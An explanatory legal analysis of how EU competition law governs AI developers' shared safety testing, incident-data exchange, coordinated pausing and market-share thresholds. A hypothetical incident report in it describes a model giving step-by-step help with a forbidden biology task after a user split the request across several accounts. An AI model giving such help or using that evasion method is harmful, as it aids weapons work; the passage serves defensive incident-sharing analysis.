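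The "results" are harder to define. A test suite developed at the centre is clearly a result. But if the red team finds a way past the safeguards of C's unreleased model, its report is arguably a result too, and A, B and D would then be entitled to read it, however commercially sensitive it was. The members should therefore define the research as the development of tests, and treat a report on a particular model as the use of a test on behalf of the model's owner. The general findings would go to every member, and the rules on information exchange would govern anything more the members wanted to share about individual models.

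If the members exploit the test suites separately in-house, the exemption also requires each to give the others access to any pre-existing know-how that is indispensable for exploiting the results. Suppose the centre's suite works only with a scoring program that D had developed for itself before the project. D would have to license the program at a price the others could afford, but it could keep its other internal tests private. This condition does not apply if the agreement provides for joint exploitation, such as running the tests at the centre.

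### Running and publishing one's own tests

The regulation does not prevent members from continuing to test their own models. It also lets them promise not to do rival research in the same field while the joint research lasts. But extending that promise to unconnected fields, or keeping it in force after the research ends, is a hardcore restriction, and a single hardcore restriction removes the exemption from the whole agreement.

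A permanent evaluation centre fits this rule badly, because a ban on members' separate testing could last as long as the joint research, which would have no end date. The members could divide the work into projects with closing dates. They would do better to leave out the ban, since separate tests may catch faults that the centre's staff have missed. A promise not to test beyond the centre's standard would be more dangerous than the ban. The European Commission gives limiting the improvement of a jointly developed product as an example of using research as cover for a cartel, and cites the carmakers' diesel case.

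The list of hardcore restrictions does not mention publication. Members could easily defend a rule that keeps the test prompts secret, because a model trained on the prompts can pass without being safe. A rule against publishing one's own scores would be harder to defend, because it would let rivals stop a developer from telling customers that its model did well, which would weaken competition on safety. The exemption might cover such a rule below the 25% threshold, but above it the members would need a good reason for the rule.

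### Promises about releases and prices

Limits on output or sales are also hardcore restrictions, with four exceptions. Parties that produce the contract product jointly may set production targets, and those that distribute it through a joint organisation may set sales targets. Parties may also divide up the exploitation of the results, for example by territory or type of use, and may agree not to sell competing products while they jointly exploit the contract product. None of these exceptions covers a promise to hold back an AI model that has failed one of the centre's tests.

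The members might try to use the centre as an intermediary instead of making that promise to one another directly. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor. The auditor tests all their models for dangerous capabilities and, when one fails, tells the other developers to pause as well. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor using objective tests could help the developers avoid automatic condemnation in an American court. This arrangement would help them little under the research exemption, because hardcore restrictions include those the parties achieve indirectly. The centre can still tell C that C's model failed, and C can decide to delay it.

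The members may not use the agreement to fix the prices of their AI models. But they can agree on what the centre charges its immediate customers for the test suites, provided that the centre distributes the suites for all of them. If each member sold licences separately, an agreed licence fee would be a hardcore restriction.

### Selling access to outsiders

The centre may sell its tests to developers that are not members, and it would be risky for the members to refuse without a good reason. The exemption covers a promise never to license the results to third parties only if the agreement provides for at least one member to exploit them commercially in the EU. Otherwise, the promise is an excluded restriction, which is less serious than a hardcore one. It must be assessed separately under Article 101, but the rest of the agreement keeps its protection if it makes sense without that clause.

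Security creates a more awkward problem. A suite that tests whether models help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous material, and the members might agree not to supply it to certain customers. But limiting the customers to whom a party may sell in response to an unsolicited request is a hardcore restriction. The only exception is for exclusive licences between the parties, not for security. The centre could avoid much of this problem by running the sensitive tests itself, so that outsiders could buy a test of their model without receiving the prompts.

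EU merger law applies to the creation of a joint venture that performs all the functions of an independent company on a lasting basis, though Article 101 still covers any coordination between the parents that the venture brings about. An evaluation centre that sold testing to the whole industry might eventually become such a venture. A centre that works mainly for its owners, using their staff and money, would probably not be independent enough for merger law to apply.

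### When an authority can withdraw the exemption

Even if the members satisfy every condition of the exemption, the Commission or a national authority can withdraw it in an individual case. The authority must prove that the agreement restricts competition and fails at least one of the four conditions of Article 101(3). This reverses the usual burden of proof on those four conditions. Withdrawal applies only to the future and does not make the members' past cooperation unlawful.

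The regulation gives examples of when withdrawing the exemption may be appropriate, and some could apply to an evaluation centre. One is an agreement that leaves outsiders with too little research capacity. If the centre hired most of the few people who can judge whether a model gives real help with making a biological weapon, other developers might struggle to test for it. Another is a refusal to license the results to outsiders without an objectively valid reason. Real security risks might be a valid reason, but wanting to keep smaller rivals from passing a test that customers expect would not be.

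The Commission can also withdraw the exemption when an agreement substantially reduces competition in innovation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Note on the Main Changes Proposed* (2023) says that the Commission strengthened this part of the rules because of concerns about research to which the market-share threshold cannot apply. In an example from the guidelines, two companies are each about 18 months from selling a new electronic component. They pool their research and abandon one of the two prototypes, and nobody else is developing anything similar. Since no market yet exists, no threshold applies and the agreement is exempt, but the Commission would probably withdraw the exemption. If members of an evaluation centre closed their own safety research teams, they would face a similar objection, especially if few independent teams remained elsewhere.

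Withdrawal of the exemption seems to be rare. The two examples the Commission cites in its guidelines date from 1991 and 1992 and concern cars and ice cream. The power to withdraw matters mostly because it means that companies with a share below 25% cannot assume they may do anything that is not on the list of hardcore restrictions.

### The 20% limit for joint production

If the members only pool routine testing, without developing anything new, they may have to rely on a separate block exemption for specialisation and joint production. In specialisation, one company stops making a product and buys it from another. In joint production, companies make it together. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1067* (2023) includes in joint production the work of preparing a service before customers receive it, such as operating a common platform. A centre that runs standard tests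 on its members' models before release could plausibly qualify.

The parties' combined market share must not exceed 20%. If they use the joint product as an input for something else they sell, the same limit also applies to their share of the market for that final product. Members of a testing centre would have trouble arguing that only the market for evaluation tools mattered, because they would be using the tests to prepare AI models for sale. At 22.5%, the four developers would be over the limit, but A, B and C would qualify without D.

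| | De Minimis Notice | Research exemption | Joint production exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for competitors | 10% combined | 25% combined | 20% combined |
| Limit for non-competitors | 15% each | None during the research | 20% combined |
| When the limit applies | Throughout | At signing, and again after seven years of joint exploitation | Throughout |
| Tolerance for growth | Up to two points over, for two successive years | Growth during the research has no effect; two further calendar years after a later rise | Two further calendar years |
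| National authorities and courts | Free to disregard it | Must apply it | Must apply it |
| A, B, C and D at 22.5% of the model market | Outside | Within | Outside |

The joint production exemption also excludes agreements to fix prices, limit output, or divide markets or customers, though the parties can decide how much their joint facility produces. They could therefore agree how many tests the centre would run each month, but not how many models each member would release. The Commission says it may withdraw this exemption, particularly in highly concentrated markets where competition is already weak.

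### How the centre would fare above 25%

Suppose a fifth developer, E, joins the research centre with 5% of the model market. The cautious assumption is that adding a member creates a new agreement, so the five would have to recalculate their combined share, which is now 27.5%. If AI models are the relevant market, they would lose the exemption. As with the 10% limit, this would not create a presumption that the centre is unlawful, and Article 101 would apply to it in the ordinary way.

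The European Commission accepts that research agreements without joint exploitation rarely restrict competition, and that basic research generally does not. Cooperation also does not usually restrict competition if the companies could not have carried out the project alone. That would help a small developer without the money or specialists for its own red team, but a large developer that already has one could hardly rely on it. The law firm Bristows argues in *The new EU R&D block exemption and guidelines* that some of the 2023 changes to the guidelines increased uncertainty, and contrasts them with a clearer passage on this point in the 2011 version.

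The Commission's nearest example is more encouraging. Two makers of vehicle components, with market shares of 15% and 20%, combine their research on improving an existing part but continue to make and sell it independently. Their combined share of 35% is well above the block exemption's 25% limit. The Commission nevertheless thinks the venture is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably, and would probably meet the conditions of Article 101(3) if it did. Three other significant manufacturers remain in the market, the part has a life of only three to five years, and one of the major manufacturers has released a new version or upgrade in each of the last three years.

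With a market share of 27.5%, the evaluation centre could make much the same arguments as the component makers. AI models become outdated faster than vehicle parts, and the members would keep developing and selling their own. They would also pool less of their research than the component makers did, especially if each member kept its own testing team. The members would still have to ensure that any commercially sensitive information they exchanged was necessary for the research.

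If the centre did restrict competition, its members would have to show that customers gained enough to make up for the harm. Savings from closing duplicate testing teams would count only if customers benefited too. Finding dangerous faults earlier would count, but the benefit is harder to measure because the Commission defines consumers as the parties' customers and later purchasers, and many of the people whom a bioweapons test protects will never use the model. The members could count the added safety of their customers, who are also members of the public, but could not simply add up the lives that a test might save around the world.

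The component example is less useful to a centre that includes nearly every leading developer. The Commission is confident in that venture largely because three strong manufacturers outside it would keep the partners under pressure with new products. Without comparable rivals outside the evaluation centre, its members would need other evidence that they still competed on safety, such as separate testing teams and a record of finding faults the centre had missed.

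## Sharing incident data and test results

No block exemption covers rivals who only exchange information. If the evaluation centre sends A, B and D a report on a fault in C's model because they need it to improve a common test, the legal protection for the research can extend to the report. The European Commission allows this when the exchange is objectively necessary for a lawful project and proportionate to it. But developers also want to warn one another about failures and attacks when they have no common project. They must then apply Article 101 themselves, using the chapter on information exchange in the Commission's 2023 guidelines.

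### What counts as commercially sensitive

The Commission worries that rivals who know one another's plans can stop competing hard without agreeing to, and that a group pooling valuable data can leave everyone outside it at a disadvantage. Information is commercially sensitive if a company in a competitive market would want to keep it from its rivals and hearing it would probably influence what they do. Prices, costs, capacity, customers and plans to enter or leave a market normally qualify.

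A one-way disclosure can be enough to trigger the presumption that companies use what they hear from rivals. If an engineer at B mentions a launch date on a call about jailbreaks, A is presumed to use that information, even if A told B nothing in return. To escape the presumption, A should say at once that it does not want such information, leave the call if the talk continues, and record its objection.

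The Commission's list of information that is generally not sensitive includes non-confidential technical issues of interest to a whole industry, such as "standards or health and safety matters". This is fairly favourable to sharing safety information, but a newly discovered way past a model's safeguards is confidential until someone publishes it, so it may not be covered.

Information can be sensitive even if it isn't directly about consumer prices. In June 2001, representatives of the five mobile network operators in the Netherlands met and discussed cutting the standard commission they paid dealers for signing up customers on monthly contracts, starting around the beginning of September. The Dutch competition authority fined the companies, and the case reached the Court of Justice as *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009). The Court held that an exchange restricts competition by object if it can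 remove uncertainty about when, how far and in what way rivals will change their conduct. The authority did not have to show a direct link to consumer prices. By that test, an AI developer takes much less legal risk by telling rivals that its filter failed last week than by telling them that it will introduce a stricter one in September.

### Age, detail and publicity

Old information is safer to share because it reveals less about what a company will do next. In past cases the Commission treated data about individual companies as historical once they were more than a year old, but it has no fixed rule. It considers, for example, whether the data are several times older than the usual length of contracts in the industry. A report on a model that its developer has since withdrawn might count as historical within months, but by then it may be of little use.

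Sharing totals is safer than sharing figures for named companies. The developers could probably publish the combined number of successful attacks on their models each quarter, sorted by type, with little risk. Totals offer less protection when the group is small. The Commission warns that in a tight and stable oligopoly, a market dominated by a few similar companies, even a total can help them collude, because each may only need to learn that "someone" has deviated from the collusion. Similarly, if an intermediary sent four developers a safety notice saying that an unnamed rival's next model had failed a weapons test, they would often guess correctly whose it was.

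Information that a company has published for legitimate reasons and made easy to find is not usually sensitive. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore gave themselves good legal protection by publishing the results of their 2025 cross-test. A private exchange can still create legal risk if it is more detailed or more frequent than the public version. With incident data, publication can reduce the legal risk but harm security, because releasing a working attack before the other developers have fixed their models would tell attackers how to use it.

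Frequent exchanges make it easier for companies to check on one another, so a monthly table of each developer's test scores is riskier than a warning sent when something goes wrong. But even a single exchange can break competition law, as the case of the Dutch operators showed after they met once.

Collusion is also easier among a few similar companies in a stable market that newcomers cannot easily enter. In one of the Commission's examples, three companies with 80% of such a market regularly exchange details of their costs, supposedly to learn from one another. The Commission thinks this may be a restriction by object, and that even aggregated figures could help them collude. AI models change much faster than the products in that example, which makes collusion harder to sustain. An exchange that is not a restriction by object can do harm only if the participants also cover a "sufficiently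 large" share of the market, and the Commission declines to put a figure on that share.

### Two cases about banks

An important recent ruling on information exchange by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Banco BPN*, concerned Portuguese banks. According to the Court's press release, *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), 14 credit institutions exchanged data every month between 2002 and 2013. They shared their current and future credit spreads (the gap between what a bank charges a borrower and what it pays for the money), their adjustments for risky customers, and how much each had lent in the previous month. The Portuguese authority fined them €225 million in 2019 for the exchange alone, without accusing them of fixing prices or dividing up customers.

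The Court ruled in July 2024 that such a "standalone" exchange can be a restriction by object if the information is both confidential and strategic. Information is confidential if it is not already known to every company active in the market. It is strategic if, combined with what is already known, it may reveal how a participant intends to compete. The Court left the Portuguese court to decide whether the banks' exchange met this test.

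The second definition could cover some incident data because it includes facts about the past. The banks' lending figures described loans already made, but the Court thought rivals could combine them with other data to work out a bank's intentions. A report that C's new model failed a test is also about the past, but C's rivals could learn from it that a new model exists and will probably be late.

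Noerr's *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* (2025), a law firm's commentary, complained that the judgment adds to companies' uncertainty. The complaint is fair, although the facts of the case were fairly extreme. Wingerter's *Autonomer Informationsaustausch als bezweckte Wettbewerbsbeschränkung* (2024) summarises the ruling as concerning detailed monthly exchanges in concentrated markets with barriers to entry. The six largest participants managed 83% of Portuguese banking assets. An occasional warning about a security flaw is very different from those exchanges.

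An earlier case, *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), is a better model for an incident database. Asnef, an association of Spanish lenders, planned to have the credit information company Equifax run a register of borrowers' credit records, including missed payments. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged the plan. The Court of Justice held that such a register does not have the object of restricting competition. It would not normally have that effect either, provided that the market was not highly concentrated, users could not tell which lender had supplied an entry, and every lender could use the register on equal terms.

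Lenders who consult such a register learn about an outside risk, then decide individually whether to lend. Developers who pooled reports of attack methods would do much the same. The comparison is weaker for test scores of unreleased models, because those scores are information about the developers themselves.

An incident database for frontier developers would have trouble meeting the Court's conditions. The market may well be too concentrated, and a report can identify a developer without naming it if it describes a feature that only that developer's model has. Equal access is the condition most within the developers' control. In 2022 the Commission closed a case against Insurance Ireland, a trade association whose members shared data on insurance claims to detect fraud, after the association promised fairer access. The participants had 98% of the market. The Commission accepted that sharing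 the data could be useful, but objected to the barriers facing insurers that wanted to join. A database run by an industry body could charge for access and require users to contribute reports, but it should admit qualified start-ups.

### Hua and Belfield's analysis, and what has changed

*AI & Antitrust* (Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2021) examines how EU competition law applies to 14 proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies. It was written by Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge.

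Hua and Belfield were wary of mutual monitoring, in which one developer audits another's work. The auditor would see confidential research. The findings would have to be recent to be useful, and nobody could aggregate them, since the purpose is to check on a particular company. The companies most worth monitoring would also be the largest. Hua and Belfield thought better safety would count as a benefit under Article 101(3), and pointed out that in 1994 the Commission had approved a joint venture in car glass partly because the new glass would protect drivers. But they expected mutual monitoring to fail the indispensability condition, because an independent body could do the work without telling rivals anything. If only rivals had the necessary skills, the companies should share as little information as possible and bar the auditor from using it for anything else.

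Hua and Belfield devoted only a few lines to incident sharing and shared red-teaming, treating them as variants of mutual monitoring and proposing the same remedy. This seems too cautious for incidents, because a company reporting one chooses what to include, whereas an audit exposes whatever the auditor needs to see. Their caution was better justified for "compute accounting", in which developers disclose how much computing power they use, since computing is one of developers' largest costs.

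Hua and Belfield considered a "heads-up" even riskier. This is a private notice to rivals before a developer publishes research or releases a model, so that they can raise safety objections. The case for it goes back to 2019, when OpenAI had to decide what to release of its GPT-2 language model without knowing how close other laboratories were to building something similar. But a heads-up discloses future plans and gives rivals an opportunity to agree on a delay. Hua and Belfield warned that it could be a restriction by object, and suggested sending the material to an outside body for review against published criteria instead.

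The article relied on the Commission's 2011 guidelines. In 2023 the Commission replaced them with guidelines that cover information exchange much more fully, so two of the article's conclusions now need adjusting.

They suggested that an exchange could probably restrict competition only if it involved companies with more than 10% of the market. That remains reasonable for ordinary technical data. Since *Banco BPN*, however, a private exchange that reveals future conduct may be a restriction by object even without a wider cartel, and under *Expedia* a small market share is then no defence.

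Their warning about the heads-up now has more support. The Commission now lists an exchange about "future product characteristics which are relevant for consumers" among those it has condemned as restrictions by object. It cites the carmakers' case, which it decided a few months after the article appeared.

In other respects the law has become clearer in the developers' favour. Companies can now resist a finding of restriction by object with evidence that an exchange has real benefits for competition. If those benefits are specific to the exchange and large enough to raise a reasonable doubt that it is harmful, the authority must examine its actual effects. The Commission has also given an example close to a safety emergency, in which producers of essential medical products face repeated shortages and their trade association collects confidential data on demand, stocks and capacity to help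 them respond. The Commission says this would not in principle be a restriction by object. It recommends that only an outside consultant see each producer's data, that the companies document their contacts and stop when the danger has passed, and that producers outside the association be able to take part. Developers facing a wave of attacks on their models could copy most of this arrangement.

### A specimen incident report

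Suppose C discovers an attack on its current model and finds that it also works on the model it plans to release next. Its safety team drafts a report for A, B and D. The table sorts the report's entries by how much they would reveal about C's commercial plans.

| Field | C's entry | Risk | Safer version | Safety value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure type | The model gave a user step-by-step help with a forbidden biology task | Low | Send as drafted | None |
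| Attack method | The user split the request among several accounts | Low | Send to security staff only | Little |
| Fix | A filter that links related conversations, with its design and running cost | Moderate | Describe the idea, leave out design and cost | Rivals must build and tune their own filter |
| Affected customers | Two named drug companies, whose accounts the attacker had stolen | High | Give the number and the industry | Rivals cannot check the same customers' accounts |
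| Unreleased capability scores | The next model scores 71% on a weapons test, up from 52% | High | Wait until release, or give them only to an intermediary | Less warning of what new models can do |
| Release date | 1 June, or July if the fix is late | Very high | Leave it out | Almost none |

Redaction works well here because C's launch date, the most commercially sensitive entry, is also the least useful for safety. A, B and D can protect their models without it. Removing the names of the two drug companies does more harm to safety, since the thief may be trying the same stolen passwords elsewhere. C could warn the two customers itself and let them tell their other suppliers, which takes longer but avoids giving rivals a customer list.

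C could remove most of the remaining legal risk by holding the whole report until its new model was on sale, when the scores and the launch date would no longer be secret. But A, B and D would then have spent several months exposed to an attack that C knew about. It would be better to split the report, with C sending the failure type and attack method the same day and the scores after the launch.

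An intermediary can preserve more of the value of sharing. C would give the full report to a trustee, an independent body under a duty of confidentiality. The trustee would try the attack on the other developers' models and tell each developer privately whether its model was vulnerable. This would keep C's scores from A and A's weaknesses from C. The trustee would need skilled staff and access to everyone's models, and A's engineers could not question the people who found the attack.

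The trustee must also keep the information it receives confidential. In 2008 an EU court upheld the Commission's finding against AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had helped to run a cartel in organic peroxides without selling any itself. A developer can also be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen that the intermediary would pass sensitive information to rivals and accepted the risk. Hua and Belfield therefore wanted any auditor to be independent of the companies that pay for it, to be open to every AI developer, and to pass on only aggregated or anonymous findings.

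The Commission also recommends clean teams, which are small groups of employees who take no part in commercial decisions and are bound to keep what they learn confidential. A clean team at B could read C's report and repair B's model without telling the sales staff why. This suits security engineers better than senior safety staff, because a responsible developer wants senior safety staff to have a say in whether and when it releases a model, which is a commercial decision. Once they have read about C's launch plans, they cannot easily advise on B's. The developer would have to leave them out of the exchange or keep information about future products from them.

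These precautions apply whether or not a public authority encouraged the exchange. Where the law allows companies to share information but lets them decide how much, Article 101 still applies to what they choose to share. This will also matter for incident reports under the EU's AI Act.

### The carmakers' exhaust cartel

Developers who stick to reports like C's are only exchanging information. The Commission's 2021 car emissions decision, reached without any evidence of price fixing, is the best guide to when technical cooperation itself becomes a cartel.

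The carmakers' systems injected a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Using more of the solution can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. EU law set minimum emission standards, and carmakers were free to exceed them and advertise that they did.

According to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks of 8 to 10 litres in cars made in Europe, enough for about 10,000 kilometres. They thought this would meet the legal limits for most cars. In 2011 they agreed on even smaller tanks. They knew all along that the technology would have cleaned better with more AdBlue.

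The carmakers also exchanged estimates of their cars' average AdBlue consumption. DieselNet reports that the Commission found this removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would sell cars cleaner than the law required, which the Commission called "over-fulfilment". The conduct lasted until 1 October 2014.

Daimler received immunity for revealing the cartel and avoided a fine of about €727 million, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). Volkswagen paid €502.3 million after reductions of 45% for cooperating with the investigation and 10% for settling. BMW paid €372.8 million after the same 10% reduction for settling. The Commission had already taken 20% off every fine because it had never before treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel.

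According to CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*, BMW called the case "uncharted territory for antitrust law". The carmakers said smaller tanks were meant to make refilling easier for customers. But all of them admitted their part in order to settle, so the Commission never had to defend its reasoning against a company that contested it. For lawyers advising AI developers, the decision is strong evidence of what the Commission will prosecute but weaker evidence of what the EU courts would uphold.

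The cooperation that the Commission did not pursue is at least as useful to developers. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the companies from the head of its competition department, explains why the department saw no reason to investigate several other joint activities. The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal Commission decision. The right-hand column below suggests each activity's nearest equivalent in AI safety.

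| What the carmakers did together | Why the department did not object | Equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company configured it separately for its own cars | A common testing program that each developer runs with its own settings |
| Concentrated joint research on liquid systems | Each remained free to develop and sell other technology | Joint research on one kind of safeguard, while members pursue others alone |
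| Standardised the filler neck | Every bottle and pump would fit, and cleaning did not suffer | A common format for incident reports |
| Wrote joint specifications for parts | These set minimum quality, and each company could demand more | A minimum set of tests that any developer may exceed |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Drivers did not choose a car on this basis | Common wording for warnings to users |
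| Planned a supply network for AdBlue | They shared demand data only in anonymous, aggregated form | Industry totals for each type of incident |

In most of these examples, the companies set a minimum standard or a common interface and each remained free to do better, but the tank agreement set a maximum. Developers can therefore agree that everyone will run at least a certain bioweapons test, but they cannot, without legal risk, assure one another that none will advertise a safer model than the rest.

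### Pausing after a failed test

A pause agreement would also set a ceiling, but it would limit the capability of AI models to make them safer, whereas the carmakers limited the cleanliness of their cars for their own convenience. Alaga and Schuett worked out the most detailed scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails stops work on it. The other developers receive a notice and pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger, and work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes the developers stop.

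In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. If C pauses because its model failed, and A pauses because it fears bad publicity, they have made no agreement, so Article 101 does not apply. The main legal risk is the notice to other developers, because they learn from it that C's launch will be late. C would do better to announce the pause publicly, which also helps customers who were waiting for the model.

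C should word that announcement carefully. The Commission advises companies to avoid public statements about steps that depend on what their competitors do, because such statements can invite rivals to coordinate. Anthropic came close to making one in 2026, in an essay on AI systems that could build their own successors. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The statement seems unlikely to breach Article 101 by itself, because it was part of a public argument about policy and nobody has shown that rivals acted on it. But consumers in the American lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact are already relying on executives' public remarks. A cautious lawyer would have preferred Anthropic to say what it would do regardless of its rivals.

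In the second version the developers sign a pausing agreement. As in the conduct the Commission condemned in the carmakers' case, competitors settle in advance how far each will develop its technology, and customers lose the chance to buy from one that would have gone further. The agreement also removes each participant's freedom to go its own way, which kept the carmakers' other projects lawful. The developers could reply that their agreement is public, temporary and tied to a measured danger, while the carmakers had no safety reason for small tanks. Those differences are real, and a court might accept that they raise enough doubt to require a study of the effects. But the Irish beef processors could not save their scheme by pointing to its good purpose, which suggests that the developers should not count on this.

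The developers could also seek an exemption under Article 101(3). Their best evidence would be the reason people propose coordinated pauses. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a single laboratory would achieve little by stopping, because the others would overtake it. If so, the agreement is indispensable to the benefit. The developers would still have to prove that their customers gain more from avoiding the danger than they lose by waiting, and that enough competition survives the pause. Both are difficult to prove about a harm that has not happened. Felstead thinks the same agreement risks automatic condemnation under American law. The Supreme Court has been hostile to the argument that competition endangers the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), it rejected the engineers' argument that they could ban competitive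 bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

In the third version, a common auditor has a separate contract with each developer and tells the others to pause when one model fails. Felstead notes that one developer's failure still holds back another's product. The auditor would probably offer less legal protection in Europe than in America, because the Commission and the EU courts treat coordination through an intermediary as coordination between the competitors. Each developer would sign knowing that its rivals had accepted the same terms, and the auditor could also be liable. Reporting each result only to the model's owner would be legally much safer, but the pause would then no longer be coordinated.

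In the fourth version, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities. The Court of Justice has long held that Article 101 covers only what companies do on their own initiative, so a developer that pauses because legislation requires it to does not breach the article. This protects only conduct that the law requires, so if a law obliged C to pause a model that had failed, and A, B and D privately agreed to pause theirs as well, their agreement would need its own justification. The developers may campaign for such a law together. In the carmakers' case, the Commission's competition department saw nothing wrong with preparing a common position on future emissions legislation, as long as the companies did not use the discussions to coordinate what they sold.

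## What market shares frontier developers hold

Whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could qualify under the 10% or 25% limit depends on which market their products belong to, and competition authorities have not settled that for AI. They have come closest to defining a market for chatbots. By one worldwide count of chatbot users, any two of the three companies have a combined share well over 25%, and Anthropic alone has more than 10%. The shares are very different under other market definitions or other measures of market share.

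### How the Commission draws a market

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024), or Market Definition Notice, describes how the Commission defines a market. A relevant market covers the products that customers regard as interchangeable, given their characteristics, price and intended use, and the area in which companies compete for those customers on similar terms. It is usually much narrower than what executives mean by "the AI market". The Commission does not normally define the market for restrictions by object, so the definition matters mainly for possible restrictions by effect, such as shared safety testing.

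Customers' readiness to switch matters most in defining a market. In the standard thought experiment, a single company controls every product in a candidate market and permanently raises prices by 5% to 10%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would switch to other products, those products also belong in the market, and the experiment starts again with the larger group.

Suppose that coding tools cost €20 a month and that serving each customer costs €8. A 5% price rise increases the profit per customer from €12 to €13, so the rise is profitable only if the company loses fewer than one customer in 13, or about 7.7%. If one in ten would move to a general chat assistant, coding tools are not a market of their own. The Commission rarely has the data for this calculation, so it mostly uses the idea to interpret other evidence, such as past switching and companies' internal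 documents.

The experiment does not work for a free product, because a 5% increase leaves a price of zero unchanged. The Commission can instead ask whether users would leave after a small but lasting drop in quality, as it did for app stores in its case against Google over Android. For a free chatbot, that drop might be a lower message limit or more advertising.

The Commission rarely widens a market on the ground that suppliers could switch to making another product. It does so only if nearly all of them could switch quickly, at little extra cost, and would want to. Stainless steel makers met this test because they could make different grades with the same equipment. Cheesemakers may not, because switching from one cheese to another can take time and money. A frontier developer can sell the same model as a chatbot or a coding tool, but a company that sells only a coding tool can't quickly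 start training frontier models. It is at most a potential competitor, and its present sales do not count towards the market for models.

A model still in training can belong to an existing market if it is clear enough what it will compete with. For research at an earlier stage, the Commission may try to define the area in which companies compete to innovate. It did this when it reviewed the merger of Dow and DuPont, which both developed crop chemicals.

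The Commission can leave a market undefined when every plausible definition leads to the same conclusion. Developers assessing their own agreement can do the same, but only if they are under the market-share limit on every plausible definition. They cannot rely on the market definition in an earlier decision, because the Commission is free to define the market differently in a later case.

### Five candidate markets

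A market for consumer assistants is the best-supported definition. Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), opened a case against Meta in July 2025 for building its Meta AI assistant into WhatsApp. It provisionally identified a market for chatbots that answer general questions, separate from messaging apps, but said the definition could stay open. The Commission took a similar view in June 2026, when it ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to WhatsApp. According to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU* (2026), the Commission wanted to protect competition in the "growing market for general-purpose AI assistants". Both cases rest on Meta's power in messaging, so they are weak authority on firms' shares of the assistant market.

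That market also includes companies that are not frontier developers. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026), the EU's competition commissioner listed the assistants that people had used on WhatsApp, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia, from Spain, and Poke, from a Californian start-up.

Model access sold to businesses is probably a separate market. A bank that wants to build a model into its own software needs a programming interface, so a consumer subscription is no substitute. It is less clear whether cheap models belong in the same market as the most capable ones. The Commission sometimes puts quite different products in one broad market and sometimes splits them up. A market limited to the most capable models would have only a few suppliers.

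Coding tools may be a third market, although general assistants also write code. Many tools run on another company's model, so one purchase can lead to sales in two markets. If a programmer pays €20 for a tool and its maker pays a developer €12 for the model, the €20 counts as the toolmaker's sale of coding tools and the €12 as the developer's sale of model access. A developer could therefore supply the models behind most coding tools while holding a small share of the coding market.

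Frontier model development would be a market for innovation, or something like one. It would probably be worldwide, because the Commission has found that research efforts usually are. Current sales are a poor guide to who will build the next model, so an authority might look at research spending. Where innovative products are still in development, the Commission may also count suppliers.

The last candidate market is evaluation services, where developers that test only their own models have no share. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, include tools for evaluating models in the cloud services they sell. The Forum therefore could not assume that its members don't compete in this market, and calculating their shares would require working out how much of a cloud customer's bill pays for evaluation.

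### What the published figures count

For products that are mostly free, the Commission may measure market shares by active users, website visits, time spent, downloads or interactions instead of sales. It gives particular weight to figures that companies use in their own business.

| Candidate market | What the figure counts | Producer and date | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistants | Active users worldwide | Sensor Tower, June 2026 | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3%, each other company under 5% |
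| Consumer assistants | Web and app sessions on six services | Graphite, September 2026 | ChatGPT over 81%, the other five under 19% together |
| Consumer assistants, on WhatsApp in Italy only | Daily users | AGCM, November 2025 | No percentages; Meta AI 500,000 to 1 million users, ChatGPT 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Model access for businesses | Sales would be the usual measure | No authority's figure | Not established |
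| Coding tools | Sales would be the usual measure | No authority's figure | Not established |
| Frontier model development | Research spending or number of developers | No authority's figure | Not established; equal shares if each developer counts once |
| Evaluation services | Sales to outsiders | No authority's figure | Not established; zero for a developer that tests only its own models |

*ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (Monavista Daily, 2026) reports Sensor Tower figures of 1.1 billion users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Google's Gemini and 245 million for Anthropic's Claude. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) also reports the decline in ChatGPT's market share. Dividing the user numbers by the market shares gives a total of about 2.4 billion. This total adds together every assistant's users, so it counts a person who uses both ChatGPT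 and Claude twice.

Graphite estimates that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of about 76 billion sessions across the six services (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Someone who opens ChatGPT 20 times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each, but nearly all of their sessions are on ChatGPT. This probably explains much of the gap between ChatGPT's 46% share of users and its 81% share of sessions. Google and Anthropic together have 38% of users, which is above the 25% limit, but if Gemini and Claude are both among the six services, they have less than 19% of sessions, which is below it.

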